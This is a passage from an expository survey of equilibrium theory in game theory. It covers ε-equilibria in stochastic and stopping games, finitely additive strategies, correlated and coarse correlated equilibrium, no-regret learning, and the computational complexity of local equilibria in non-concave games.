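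Changing the tie-breaking rule is reasonable if the original rule was only a convenient assumption. For example, customers who see no difference between two shops need not split equally. It is less reasonable if the rule is a real part of the game, as when an auction house tosses a coin between equal bids. Matthew Jackson and Jeroen Swinkels showed in 2005 that the choice of rule makes no difference in a large class of auctions.

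The replacement payoffs can also remove a player's best option. Suppose a player names a number from 0 to 1 and earns that number, except that naming 0 earns 2. Numbers close to 0 earn almost nothing, so Simon and Zame's method allows the analyst to replace the 2 with 0. The solution is then to name 1 and earn 1, although naming 0 earns 2 in the original game. Khan and colleagues use a two-player version of this example to argue against changing the payoffs.

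### Everett's penny game

Hugh Everett studied games that may never end. In one, a hider conceals a penny heads or tails up, and a guesser names a side. If the guess is right, the guesser wins the penny and the game ends. If the guesser wrongly says heads, the game ends and nobody pays. If the guesser wrongly says tails, they play again. Nobody pays if the game goes on forever.

The outcome depends only on the round in which the hider first hides tails and the round in which the guesser first says heads. If the hider's round comes first, the guesser is still saying tails and wins. If the guesser's round comes first, the penny is still heads up and the guesser also wins. The guesser loses only if both choose the same round or both wait forever.

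A guesser who picks a round at random from the first 100 therefore wins with probability at least 0.99. This strategy and any strategy for the hider form a 0.01-equilibrium, because neither player can gain more than 0.01 by switching. A longer list of rounds gives a smaller ε. In an exact equilibrium, the guesser would have to win with certainty, because otherwise picking from a long enough list would do better. But any ordinary mixture the guesser uses gives a positive probability to some round, or to never saying heads. The hider can match that choice and hold the guesser's chance of winning below 1, so there is no exact equilibrium.

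The payoff is discontinuous because the game can go on forever. A guesser who says heads with a tiny probability each round eventually beats a hider who always hides heads, but a guesser who never says heads gets nothing. Discounting removes this discontinuity. If a penny loses 1 per cent of its value each round, the game has an exact equilibrium in which the guesser says heads once in 11 rounds on average.

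### Stochastic games and the Big Match

Everett's game is a stochastic game, in which the players' actions in each state determine both their current payoffs and the probability of moving to each state next. If there are finitely many players, states and actions, and players discount the future, there is always an exact equilibrium in which each player's mixture depends only on the current state. Theorists have found existence much harder to settle for games in which players care about their long-run average payoff.

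The best-known example is the Big Match, which Dean Gillette introduced in 1957. Each day player 2 chooses 0 or 1, and player 1 earns 1 from player 2 by predicting the choice correctly. If player 1 ever predicts 1, that day's result repeats forever. Player 2 can hold player 1 to an average of 1/2 by tossing a coin every day.

Player 1 cannot guarantee anything with a fixed daily chance of predicting 1. If the chance is positive, player 2 always chooses 0, and player 1 eventually predicts 1 wrongly and earns nothing from then on. If the chance is zero, player 2 always chooses 1 and player 1 never earns anything.

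David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson solved the problem in 1968 with a strategy that depends on the history of play. Player 1 keeps a score that starts at N, rises by 1 whenever player 2 chooses 0 and falls by 1 whenever player 2 chooses 1. At a score of s, player 1 predicts 1 with probability 1/(s + 1)². This guarantees a long-run average of at least

N / (2(N + 1)),

which is 0.495 for N = 99. To check this, let G(s) = s/(2(s + 1)) be the guarantee at score s. If player 2 chooses 0, a prediction of 1 earns nothing, and otherwise the score rises to s + 1. The average guarantee is then (1 − 1/(s + 1)²) × G(s + 1), which equals G(s). If player 2 chooses 1, the average is also G(s). If player 1 never predicts 1, the score never falls below zero, so player 2 must have chosen 0 about half the time or more, and player 1 predicted all of those choices correctly.

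Player 1 has no strategy that guarantees exactly 1/2. Player 2 can toss coins until a day when player 1 might predict 1, choose 0 on that day and then return to coin tosses. This brings player 1's average below 1/2. Never predicting 1 also fails to guarantee 1/2, as shown above. The Big Match therefore has an ε-equilibrium for every ε above 0 but no exact one.

Jean-François Mertens and Abraham Neyman later proved that both players have such near-optimal strategies in every two-player zero-sum stochastic game with finitely many states and actions. In 2000 Nicolas Vieille proved that every finite two-player stochastic game has an ε-equilibrium for every ε above 0, including games where the players' interests partly agree. In these results, the same strategy profile works for every sufficiently long horizon, so the players don't need to know exactly when the game will end. Neyman's *Robust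 Optimization in Stochastic Games* (2026) showed that a single profile can also remain an ε-equilibrium when the players slightly misjudge how much they or others care about the future.

### Three or more players

With three players, even a game that is the same every day may require strategies that change from day to day. János Flesch, Frank Thuijsman and Koos Vrieze published an example in 1997. Three players sit in a circle and each day choose whether to continue or quit. The game ends when somebody quits. A player who quits alone gets 1, the next player in the circle gets 3 and the third gets 0. If two players quit together, the one sitting directly after the other gets 0, while the other quitter and the player who continued get 1 each. Everyone gets 0 if all three quit together or if nobody ever quits.

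This game has no equilibrium in which each player quits with the same probability every day, but it has an exact equilibrium in which the players take turns. Player 1 quits with probability 1/2 on day 1, player 2 on day 2, and player 3 on day 3, and then the cycle repeats. On day 1 the expected payoffs are 1, 2 and 1. Players 1 and 3 each expect 1 whether they quit or wait, and quitting would cut player 2's expected payoff from 2 to 1/2, so nobody can gain by deviating. *Quitting Games* describes a four-player game of the same type whose simplest equilibrium repeats every two days.

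It is not known whether every finite stochastic game with three or more players has an ε-equilibrium for every ε above 0. Neyman called this a foundational open problem in July 2026. Eilon Solan proved in 1999 that three-player absorbing games do. In an absorbing game, play can leave only one state, and then stays in the next state forever. *Undiscounted Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Absorbing Games with Non-Rectangular Absorption Structure* (2025) proves the same for some absorbing games with more players, in which everyone earns nothing until play changes state and a positive amount afterwards.

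In a stopping game, as in the game with the circle, play ends when somebody stops, but the payoffs can also depend on random events that everyone observes. In *Multiplayer Stopping Games with a Conditionally Atomless Filtration* (November 2026), Simon, Solan and Tomkowicz proved that every three-player stopping game in discrete time has an ε-equilibrium for every ε above 0, provided that the largest possible payoff has a finite average. The proof uses turn-taking like that in the example above. Simon and colleagues also proved the result for more players if everyone keeps observing enough fresh randomness, such as an endless series of coin tosses, which the players can use to agree on who should stop next. The general case with four or more players remains open. In continuous time, some three-player stopping games have no ε-equilibrium for small ε.

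Even when equilibria exist, it can be impossible to decide what payoffs they allow. *Algorithms for Equilibria in Concurrent Stopping Games* (Henzinger and Thejaswini, 2026) studies stochastic games that are certain to end, whatever the players do. No algorithm can always decide whether such a game has an exact equilibrium with payoffs in a given range, even when there are only ten players. If the algorithm may answer either way in cases within ε of the borderline, the problem can be solved in exponential time.

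### Equilibria that no one can sample from

Khan and colleagues proved in July 2026 that every game with bounded payoffs has an exact equilibrium if players may use finitely additive mixed strategies. The theorem allows any number of players, any action sets and any jumps in the payoffs. In an ordinary probability distribution, the probability of a set of separate outcomes is the sum of their probabilities, even if the set is an infinite list. A finitely additive distribution has to meet this condition only for finite lists. It can therefore give the set of all whole numbers a probability of one while giving each particular number a probability of zero.

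In Everett's game, the guesser can choose when to say heads in this way. Whatever round the hider picks, the guesser has zero probability of picking the same one and wins with probability 1. This is an exact equilibrium. In the shop game, shop 1 can give probability 1 to every stretch of road leading up to the mark, however short, and probability 0 to the mark itself. The shops then get shares of 0.8 and 0.2, with no change to the tie-breaking rule.

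The proof, like Tijs's, starts from games with finite lists of actions, each of which has a Nash equilibrium. The lists grow so that any given action eventually joins them. Khan and colleagues define convergence so that the probability of every set of actions must converge. Finitely additive distributions always have a limit point in this sense, but it may not be an ordinary distribution. For example, the strategy "name N" has no ordinary limit as N grows. Since no action on the lists offers a gain, no single action offers a gain in the limit. The same argument turns ε-equilibria for smaller and smaller ε into an exact finitely additive equilibrium.

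In Wald's game, both players can use a strategy that exceeds any given number with probability 1. A player who switches to a specific number then loses with certainty, so neither has a reason to switch. But if neither switches, the winner depends on the order in which we average over their numbers. Player 2 always wins if we average over player 2's number first, and player 1 always wins if we average over player 1's first. With ordinary probabilities and bounded payoffs, the order makes no difference.

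Khan and colleagues therefore make the joint distribution of both players' choices part of the equilibrium, but player 1's average payoff can still be anything from −1 to 1. If we accept only limits of finite games, player 1's payoff must be −1, 0 or 1, because the players tie if their lists of numbers reach equally far, and otherwise the player whose list reaches further wins. The payoff in the generals' game also depends on which finite games we use. General 1 averages 0.4 if both generals can choose amounts equally close to half a unit, and 1/3 if General 2 can get closer.

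Game theorists had already used such strategies in zero-sum stochastic games in the 1990s, according to *Existence of equilibria in countable games* (2012). In 1950, Samuel Karlin had claimed that they give an equilibrium in every zero-sum game on the unit square with bounded, measurable payoffs. Khan and colleagues show that Karlin's proof fails because he ignored the order of averaging. In their counterexample, each player's strategy is a best response to the other's, but both players have an expected payoff of −1, which is impossible in a zero-sum game. Requiring that the order never matter avoids this problem, but it limits the theory to games that Glicksberg had already covered.

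No one can carry out a purely finitely additive strategy exactly, because any procedure that tosses coins and always ends by naming a number gives ordinary probabilities, which add up to 1 over all the numbers. In Everett's game, a player can approximate the strategy with a long list of rounds and lose very little. In Wald's game, every approximation lets some player gain nearly 1 or more by deviating. The new equilibria are therefore easier to interpret in games that already have ε-equilibria for every ε > 0.

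Khan and colleagues reply that an infinite game is a model of a large finite one. If two finite versions have different solutions, the infinite model has left out something that matters, such as which player can name larger numbers. This is a good reason to examine the finite versions, but an analyst who knows which one applies could apply Nash's theorem to it directly.

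## Correlated and coarse correlated equilibrium

In a mixed Nash equilibrium, players randomise independently. If their choices can depend on a shared source of chance, as drivers' choices depend on a traffic light, the equilibrium conditions become linear inequalities. In a game small enough to write out as a payoff table, a solution is then easy to compute, and players who follow simple learning rules approach the set of solutions.

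### Recommendations from a mediator

Aumann (1974), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, introduced what economists now call correlated equilibrium. Suppose a mediator draws an action profile from a joint distribution p that everyone knows, and tells each player only their own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if nobody can gain by disobeying while the others obey. That is, for every player i, every recommended action x and every alternative y,

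Σ p(x, a₋ᵢ) · [uᵢ(y, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(x, a₋ᵢ)] ≤ 0,

where the sum runs over all combinations a₋ᵢ of the others' actions. Once player i hears x, the probability of each a₋ᵢ is proportional to p(x, a₋ᵢ), so the inequality means that y earns no more than x on average, given what i now knows.

Moulin and Vial (1978), in *Strategically zero-sum games*, used a weaker condition, which defines coarse correlated equilibrium. Each player must decide whether to take part before hearing a recommendation, and the only alternative is a fixed action y. For every i and y,

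Σ p(a) · [uᵢ(y, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(a)] ≤ 0,

where the sum now runs over all action profiles a.

Every mixed Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium. If players randomise independently, a player learns nothing about the others' actions from their own recommendation, so the condition reduces to the Nash condition that every action played with positive probability is a best response. Every correlated equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium, because summing the correlated equilibrium inequalities for a fixed deviation y over all recommendations x gives the coarse inequality for y.

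In Shapley's game, suppose the mediator picks with equal probability among the six outcomes in which one player earns 1. If Row is told to play 1, Column has been told to play 1 or 3 with equal probability. Row earns 1/2 on average by obeying, 1/2 by switching to 3 and 0 by switching to 2, so Row can't gain by disobeying. The same holds for every other recommendation to either player. Each player earns 1/2 on average, compared with 1/3 in the Nash equilibrium. Since the two payoffs never sum to more than 1, no arrangement could give both players more than 1/2.

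Suppose the mediator makes the numbers match with probability w and makes Column win with probability 1 − w, with the three outcomes of each kind equally likely. Each player still uses each number a third of the time, so a player who ignores the mediator and always plays the same number earns 1/3. The distribution is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium for any w from 1/3 to 2/3. But if Column hears 1, Row has heard 1 with probability w and 2 otherwise, so Column does better by switching to 3 when w is above 1/2. Row does better by disobeying when w is below 1/2, for the same reason, so the distribution is a correlated equilibrium only when w = 1/2.

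The two concepts coincide when each player has two actions, because committing to heads in advance changes a player's action only when the recommendation is tails. In matching pennies, the only equilibrium of either kind is the Nash equilibrium. Row follows the recommendations only if heads–heads is at least as likely as heads–tails, and tails–tails is at least as likely as tails–heads. Column follows them only if tails–heads is at least as likely as heads–heads, and heads–tails is at least as likely as tails–tails. Together, these conditions make all four outcomes equally likely.

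### Existence without Nash's theorem

Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, so Nash's theorem guarantees that every finite game has a correlated equilibrium. In 1989, Hart and Schmeidler's *Existence of Correlated Equilibria* gave a more elementary proof based on linear duality. Von Stengel's *Correlated Equilibria* presents this proof as a zero-sum game between two new players, whom we can call the proposer and the challenger.

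The proposer picks an action profile. The challenger picks one of the original players and a switch for that player, from some action x to another action y. If the player uses x in that profile, the proposer receives the amount the player would lose by switching to y, which may be negative. Otherwise the proposer receives nothing. If a mixed strategy gives the proposer an expected payoff of at least zero against every challenge, it satisfies all the inequalities above, so it is a correlated equilibrium.

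By the minimax theorem, a form of linear duality, such a mixture exists if the proposer can average at least zero against each mixture of challenges separately. A mixture of challenges amounts to a plan that moves each player between actions with certain probabilities. Suppose the plan moves a player from action 1 to action 2 every time, and from 2 to 1 half the time. If the player uses action 1 with probability 1/3 and action 2 with probability 2/3, the moves leave these probabilities unchanged. If every player has such a stationary distribution and they all act independently, the plan changes nobody's expected payoff, and the proposer averages exactly zero. A stationary distribution always exists and can be found by solving linear equations, so the proof does not need the fixed-point theorems of Brouwer or Kakutani. Hart and Schmeidler also extended the result to infinite games, including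 some that have no Nash equilibrium.

### Solving for one

Both sets of conditions are linear in the probabilities p(a), so a linear program can find a correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table. For Shapley's game, the program for correlated equilibrium has nine unknown probabilities and twelve incentive inequalities. A linear program can also find the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. This method does not work for Nash equilibrium, which adds the nonlinear condition that p be a product of the players' separate mixtures.

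The table becomes too large to handle when there are many players. With 30 players and two actions each, the program has over a billion unknowns but only 60 inequalities. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2008), in *Computing correlated equilibria in multi-player games*, avoided this by working on the dual problem, in which the challenger looks for a plan that beats every profile. The dual has only 60 unknowns, and Hart and Schmeidler's proof shows that it has no solution. The algorithm searches for one anyway, and computes the matching stationary distributions for each plan it tries. After polynomially many steps, these distributions are enough to rule out every plan, and some mixture of them is a correlated equilibrium. The method works if each player has a manageable number of actions and expected payoffs can be calculated quickly when players randomise independently. Jiang and Leyton-Brown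 (2013), in *Polynomial-time Computation of Exact Correlated Equilibrium in Compact Games*, modified it after other researchers showed that rounding could prevent it from reaching an exact equilibrium.

### Learning by avoiding regret

Players can also approach these equilibria without a mediator. Suppose they play the same game for T rounds, and let p(a) be the share of rounds in which they chose profile a. How much more would player i have earned per round by always using y? The answer is

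Σ p(a) · [uᵢ(y, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(a)],

which is the left-hand side of the coarse inequality. So if no player could have gained more than ε per round from any fixed action, the record of play is a coarse correlated equilibrium with tolerance ε. In no-regret learning, this average gain tends to zero.

The multiplicative weights algorithm achieves this whatever the other players do. With payoffs between 0 and 1, it gives each action a weight of e^(ηS), where S is the total that the action would have earned so far and η is a small constant, and plays each action with probability proportional to its weight. To bound the regret, consider the sum of all the weights. It starts at m, the number of actions, and ends no lower than e^(ηG), where G is the total payoff of the best fixed action. In a round where the player expects to earn g, the sum grows by a factor of at most e^(ηg + η²/8). Combining these facts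 shows that the average regret is at most ln m/(ηT) + η/8. With the best choice of η, this is

√(ln m / 2T).

Reducing average regret to 0.01 takes about 5,500 rounds with three actions and 34,500 with a thousand. The bound concerns expected payoffs, so it applies directly to the average of the players' mixtures over the rounds. Drawing actions from those mixtures adds random variation that shrinks over time.

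Only this average converges. Suppose the players in Shapley's game keep moving around the loop of six profiles from the first section, one step per round. Over many rounds they visit each profile equally often, so the distribution of profiles played approaches the correlated equilibrium in which each player earns 1/2. Yet in every round, one player earns 0 and could have earned 1 by choosing a different number.

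Players approach correlated equilibrium under a stronger condition, low average swap regret. For each action x, a player considers only the rounds in which they played x, rather than the whole record, and calculates the most they could have gained by playing a single action y in those rounds instead. Swap regret is the sum of these gains over all actions x. If no player's average swap regret exceeds ε, the record is a correlated equilibrium with tolerance ε, again because the average gains are the left-hand sides of the inequalities.

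Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed in 2007 how to build a low-swap-regret algorithm from any no-regret algorithm. The player runs one copy of the algorithm for each action. The copy for action x outputs a mixture of actions to play in place of x, and together these mixtures form a plan like the challenger's in Hart and Schmeidler's proof. The player draws an action from the plan's stationary distribution, which the replacements leave unchanged. Each copy then receives the round's payoffs scaled by the probability of its action. Because the copy for x has little regret, no fixed replacement for x would have earned much more. Reaching an average swap regret of ε with m actions takes on the order of m ln m/ε² rounds, so the number of rounds now grows roughly in proportion to the number of actions rather than to its logarithm.

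### What correlation requires

In the learning process, players choose independently within each round, and their choices become correlated because they react to the same history. Players who meet only once have no such history and need a signal. In many cases the signal must also be private. If the mediator announced the whole profile in Shapley's game, whoever was about to earn nothing would switch.

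In 1987, Aumann justified correlated equilibrium without a mediator. He objected that players have reason to play their part in a Nash equilibrium only if they expect the others to play theirs, which is circular unless they have some other basis for that expectation. According to Forges and Ray (2024), he proved that correlated equilibria are exactly the outcomes possible when players start from the same probabilities for all events, including each other's choices, and it is common knowledge that everyone maximises their expected payoff given their information. This replaces a shared signal with shared initial beliefs, which is also a strong assumption.

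The set of equilibria can be large. Forges and Ray describe an experiment that used this version of the game Chicken:

| | Column: push | Column: yield |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: push** | 2, 2 | 17, 11 |
| **Row: yield** | 11, 17 | 14, 14 |

Row's payoff is 11 or 17 in the two pure Nash equilibria and 13.25 in the mixed one. A mediator who chooses at random between the pure equilibria can give Row any average from 11 to 17, and Row never gets less than 11, because yielding guarantees that much. Correlated equilibrium therefore barely narrows down how the players will divide the gains. The set of correlated equilibria can also have a complicated shape. *Structure of extreme correlated equilibria* (2011) shows that the number of its corner points, whose averages make up the whole set, can exceed the number of corresponding Nash equilibria by more than an exponential factor.

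In other games, players gain nothing from correlation. Forges and Ray note that it cannot improve on the Nash payoffs in two-player zero-sum games. When firms with constant unit costs and linear demand choose how much to produce, the only correlated equilibrium is the Nash equilibrium.

People respond to mediators in the laboratory. In an experiment by Duffy and Feltovich (2010), people playing Chicken followed about 75 per cent of recommendations when these formed a correlated equilibrium, but only 53 per cent when they did not. Because Chicken has only two actions, some choices would match the recommendations even if people ignored them. Forges and Ray add that it is hard to tell why people obey or disobey, since a player may misjudge the conditional probabilities or doubt that the other player is rational.

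### Strictly dominated actions

An action is strictly dominated if another action earns more whatever the others do. A correlated equilibrium never recommends such an action, because the player would switch on hearing it. Coarse correlated equilibria can include them, as this game from Moulin and Vial shows:

| | Column: left | Column: middle | Column: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row: top** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |
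| **Row: middle** | 1, 4 | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Row: bottom** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |

Top always earns Row more than bottom, and left always earns Column more than middle. Once both players drop their dominated actions, top is best for Row and then left is best for Column, so top–left is the only correlated equilibrium, and each player earns 3. But playing the three diagonal outcomes with equal probability is a coarse correlated equilibrium in which each player earns 4 on average. A player who opts out in advance and plays a fixed action earns at most 8/3. A third of the time, however, Row must play bottom and earn 2 when top would earn 4, and a third of the time Column must play middle and earn 2 when left would earn 4, so the arrangement works only if the players commit to it before they know which action it will require.

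Some no-regret players can reach this outcome. If two players step through the diagonal together, and each would switch to multiplicative weights if the other stopped cooperating, neither has any regret. Players who use multiplicative weights from the start cannot reach it, because the total for bottom falls further behind the total for top each round, and the probability of playing bottom shrinks towards zero. The set of coarse correlated equilibria is therefore an outer limit on what no-regret learners can reach, and a particular algorithm may reach only a small part of it.

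### Φ-equilibrium

Both concepts are special cases of Φ-equilibrium, where Φ is a set of deviation rules. A rule φ replaces each strategy a player might use with another strategy. A joint distribution is a Φ-equilibrium with tolerance ε if, for every player i and every rule φ in that player's set, the average of

uᵢ(φ(xᵢ), x₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(x)

over profiles x drawn from the distribution is at most ε. If Φ contains only rules that always output the same strategy, this gives coarse correlated equilibrium. If it contains every possible rule, it gives correlated equilibrium. The learning argument works for any Φ: when no rule in Φ would have gained a player more than ε per round, average play is a Φ-equilibrium with tolerance ε.

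The choice of Φ matters most when there are too many strategies to list. In poker, a strategy is a plan for every hand and every sequence of bets. Even a player with only 30 yes-or-no decisions has over a billion strategies. At ε = 0.01, the formula for multiplicative weights then gives about 104,000 rounds, but Blum and Mansour's method would need on the order of 200 trillion. Researchers therefore treat a strategy as a point in d-dimensional space, where d is roughly the number of decisions, and look for sets Φ that keep the number of rounds polynomial in d.

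Fast algorithms for all linear rules appeared in 2024. *Learning and Computation of Φ-Equilibria at the Frontier of Tractability* (Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2025) extended them to any family of rules that k numbers can describe, which includes polynomials of a fixed degree. Its learning algorithm takes poly(k)/ε² rounds. The paper also proves that for small ε, some problems require at least about √k/4 rounds, so the number of rounds must grow with k in the worst case.

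Blum and Mansour's method needs a strategy distribution that the deviation plan φ leaves unchanged, which is easy to find for a linear plan but can be very hard for a nonlinear one. Zhang and colleagues showed that it is enough for the average strategy to stay the same when φ is applied to every strategy in the distribution. Such a distribution can be approximated by starting at any strategy x, applying φ repeatedly and giving equal weight to the first N points. Applying φ to each of these points drops x from the list and adds one new point at the end, so the average moves by at most 1/N of the distance between x and the new point.

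| Rules in Φ | Equilibrium | Rounds needed with d-dimensional strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Coarse correlated | Polynomial in d and 1/ε |
| Linear | Linear correlated | About d²/ε² |
| Polynomials of fixed degree | Between linear and correlated | Polynomial in d and 1/ε |
| All | Correlated | Can be exponential in d when ε is small |

The figure for linear rules comes from *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* (2026), which gives an algorithm with total regret of order d√T and proves that no algorithm can do better in general.

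### Why full correlated equilibrium can be hard

For the set of all rules, algorithms from 2024 avoid the dependence on the number of actions, but the number of rounds they need grows exponentially with 1/ε. *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses* (2026) describes the choice between this growth and a polynomial dependence on the number of actions as unavoidable without further structure. The same paper shows that if each action is a single number and losses are convex, an algorithm can keep total swap regret growing only about as fast as √T.

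*The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) proves that in games with sequential moves, even a learner with unlimited computing power may need a number of rounds exponential in a power of d to bring average swap regret below one over some power of d when facing an adversary. *Efficient Swap Regret Minimization in Combinatorial Bandits* (2026) restates an earlier bound of this kind for choices among combinations of d items. Average swap regret can stay above a constant divided by (log T)⁶ until the number of rounds T is exponential in a small power of d.

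These bounds concern learning against an adversary, so they leave open whether an algorithm that knows the whole game could compute a correlated equilibrium quickly. In May 2026, Anagnostides and colleagues showed that in some games computing one is as hard as finding the fixed point of a contraction, a map that brings all points closer together. In October, *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* strengthened this to PPAD-hardness, which makes the problem as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium.

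The proof uses a game of imitation. Let f be a continuous map from a d-dimensional cube to itself. Player 1 picks a point x and wants it close to player 2's point y, while player 2 wants y close to f(x). In a pure Nash equilibrium, x = y = f(x), so x is a fixed point of f. In a correlated equilibrium, player 1's best reply to a recommendation is the average of the points that player 2 may have received, and player 2's best reply is the average of the possible values of f(x). Each point recommended to player 1 is therefore a weighted average of the values of f at points recommended to player 1. A finite set of points with this property is called a fixed set. For example, if f turns a disc by a third of a circle, any three points spaced evenly around the centre form a fixed set, although only the centre is a fixed point.

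Finding a fixed set would be easier than finding a fixed point if f could be arbitrary, so the proof replaces f with a slower map that moves each point only a small fraction α of the way towards its image under f. Suppose k points form a cycle under the slower map. Each step is short, so the points are close together, and f moves them all in nearly the same direction by nearly the same amount. But the steps around a cycle must sum to zero, so this movement must be close to zero, and every point in the cycle is nearly a fixed point of f. A general fixed set can mix several images, so the proof runs many copies of f at different speeds at once.

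If the number of profiles in the equilibrium is capped at any power of d, the problem is PPAD-hard at some tolerance ε that is one over a power of d. Without such a cap the problem is easier, because applying f about 1/ε times produces a fixed set with an error of ε. The same hardness holds, for a fixed number of players, in games where each player's strategy set is a polytope and payoffs are linear in each player's own strategy. At a tolerance of one over a power of the game's size, this result depends on the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture.

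Some games with many strategies remain tractable. *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) studies games that last a fixed number of stages and in which everyone sees the current state. The difficulty is that each player learns their entire plan in advance. Suppose player 1 can stop and take 1.25, or continue to a second stage where a coin toss gives one player 2 and the other 1. Continuing gives player 1 an average of 1.5. But if player 1 learns from the plan that they would get 1, they stop and take 1.25.

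They solve this by using, at each stage, a correlated equilibrium in which a player's expected payoff is the same for every recommendation, so knowing future recommendations gives the player no reason to deviate. The six-outcome equilibrium of Shapley's game has this property, with an expected payoff of 1/2 for every recommendation. For a fixed number of players, the algorithm runs in time polynomial in the size of the game and 1/ε.

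In general games with sequential moves, players may not see everything that has happened, and the game no longer splits into separate stages. Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD*, proved that finding an exact correlated equilibrium of such a game is no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game, as long as players remember their own past moves and observations. Their method starts from a very accurate approximate Nash equilibrium, reduces it to a short list of profiles and solves a linear program for exact probabilities on that list. A game with 100 possible endings needs at most 9,901 profiles. With a particular limit of this kind on the length of the list, the problem is PPAD-complete even for two players. Without the limit, nobody knows whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists. Cheval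 and colleagues also cite a proof that deciding whether a game has a correlated equilibrium with a total payoff above a given threshold is EXPTIME-hard, which rules out a polynomial-time algorithm.

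## Local equilibrium in games with non-concave payoffs

Most fast algorithms for correlated play require each player's payoff to be linear, or at least concave, in that player's own strategy. A payoff is concave if a weighted average of two strategies always earns at least the same weighted average of their payoffs. Any weighted average of two best responses is then also a best response, as Kakutani's theorem requires. A game therefore has a pure Nash equilibrium if its payoffs are continuous, each player's payoff is concave in that player's own strategy, and each strategy set is convex, closed and bounded. Without concavity, a player may have two best responses that are far apart, with every strategy between them earning less.

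Neural networks lead to non-concave payoffs. Suppose a player chooses two weights, w₁ and w₂, each between −1 and 1, and earns −(w₁w₂ − 1)². The pairs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both earn the maximum of 0, but the pair halfway between them, (0, 0), earns −1. *On Tractable Φ-Equilibria in Non-Concave Games* (Cai, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2024) gives as examples generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fake data and another tries to detect it, and settings in which several agents learn at once.

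### The (x − y)² game

Suppose a maximiser picks a number x from 0 to 1, a minimiser picks a number y from the same range, and the minimiser pays the maximiser (x − y)². If the numbers differ, the minimiser would do better by matching x. If they are equal, the maximiser earns 0 and could earn at least 1/4 by moving to the end of the range farther from y. The game therefore has no pure Nash equilibrium.

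The game also has no pure ε-equilibrium for any ε below 1/8. The minimiser's regret is (x − y)², and the maximiser's is at least 1/4 − (x − y)², because one end of the range is at least 1/2 away from y. The two regrets add up to at least 1/4, so one of them is at least 1/8.

In the only mixed equilibrium, the minimiser plays 1/2 and the maximiser plays 0 or 1 with equal probability. The maximiser's payoff is 1/4, the highest possible against 1/2. The minimiser's expected loss against the maximiser's mixed strategy is (y² + (1 − y)²)/2, which is lowest at y = 1/2.

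Mixing works here because the strategies are single numbers and two of them are enough. Glicksberg's theorem guarantees a mixed equilibrium in larger games of this kind too, but the players may have to mix over infinitely many strategies. Cai and colleagues restate an example by Samuel Karlin in which both players again pick numbers from 0 to 1, and the first receives

Σ 2⁻ⁿ · (xⁿ − 1/(n + 1)) · (yⁿ − 1/(n + 1))

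from the second, summed over n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. In its only mixed equilibrium, both players draw their numbers uniformly from the whole range.

Restricting players to a grid of strategies gives an approximate equilibrium, but a grid with ten values for each of 100 weights has 10¹⁰⁰ points. Finding an exact mixed, correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium is NP-hard even in a game with one player, because it requires maximizing a non-concave function.

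### First-order Nash equilibrium

A weaker condition considers only the direction in which each player's payoff starts to rise. Let gᵢ(x) be the gradient of player i's payoff with respect to i's own strategy xᵢ, which is the list of its slopes in each coordinate. The profile x is a first-order Nash equilibrium if, for every player i and every strategy w open to i,

⟨gᵢ(x), w − xᵢ⟩ ≤ 0.

The left-hand side is the rate at which i's payoff starts to change as i moves from xᵢ towards w. If a strategy is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, the condition applies to each number separately. The payoff's slope in that number must be zero if the number is strictly between 0 and 1, but it can be negative at 0 and positive at 1, because the player cannot move past either end. With concave payoffs, every first-order equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, because a concave payoff never rises faster than its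 initial slope.

A first-order equilibrium always exists if the strategy sets are convex and compact and the payoff gradients are continuous. Suppose every player takes a step along their gradient and then moves to the nearest point in their strategy set. This rule is continuous, so by Brouwer's theorem it leaves some profile unchanged. At that profile, each player's gradient is either zero or points straight out of the strategy set, which is the first-order condition. The argument works without concavity because the rule sends each profile to a single point, whereas a player's set of best responses may consist of separate pieces when payoffs are not concave.

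In the (x − y)² game, the slope of each player's payoff in their own number is 2(x − y). If x is greater than y, the minimiser's slope is positive and y can be raised, so the condition fails. If x is less than y, the slope is negative and y can be lowered, so it fails again. The first-order equilibria are therefore exactly the profiles with x = y. At each of them the maximiser earns 0, its lowest possible payoff, compared with 1/4 in the mixed equilibrium. The maximiser's slope is zero there because its payoff is at a minimum.

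Players who follow their slopes can end up at one of these profiles. Suppose they start at x = 0.6 and y = 0.4 and move at equal speed. Both slopes are 0.4, so x and y rise together, 0.2 apart, until x reaches 1. After that, x stays at 1 and y rises towards it. Play converges to (1, 1), where the maximiser earns 0 but could earn 1 by jumping to x = 0.

A stricter local condition would exclude these profiles, but a profile that meets it may not exist. Cai and colleagues use this game, with numbers from −1 to 1, to show that there may be no profile at which each player's strategy locally maximizes their payoff. The same example shows that there may also be no profile that meets a condition on both the slope and the curvature of the payoffs.

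### Small steps and small gains

*The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) studies approximate local equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. A profile is an (ε, δ)-local equilibrium if neither player can gain ε or more by moving a distance of at most δ. Another approach requires that no player moves by more than ε after taking one gradient step and, if necessary, returning to the strategy set.

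The size of δ determines how small ε can be. Suppose moving a player's strategy by a distance d changes the gradient by at most Ld. A step of length δ then gains at most Lδ²/2 more than its first-order change in payoff. At a first-order equilibrium that change is never positive, so no step of length δ gains more than Lδ²/2. In the (x − y)² game L is 2, so with δ = 0.1 the maximiser can gain at most 0.01.

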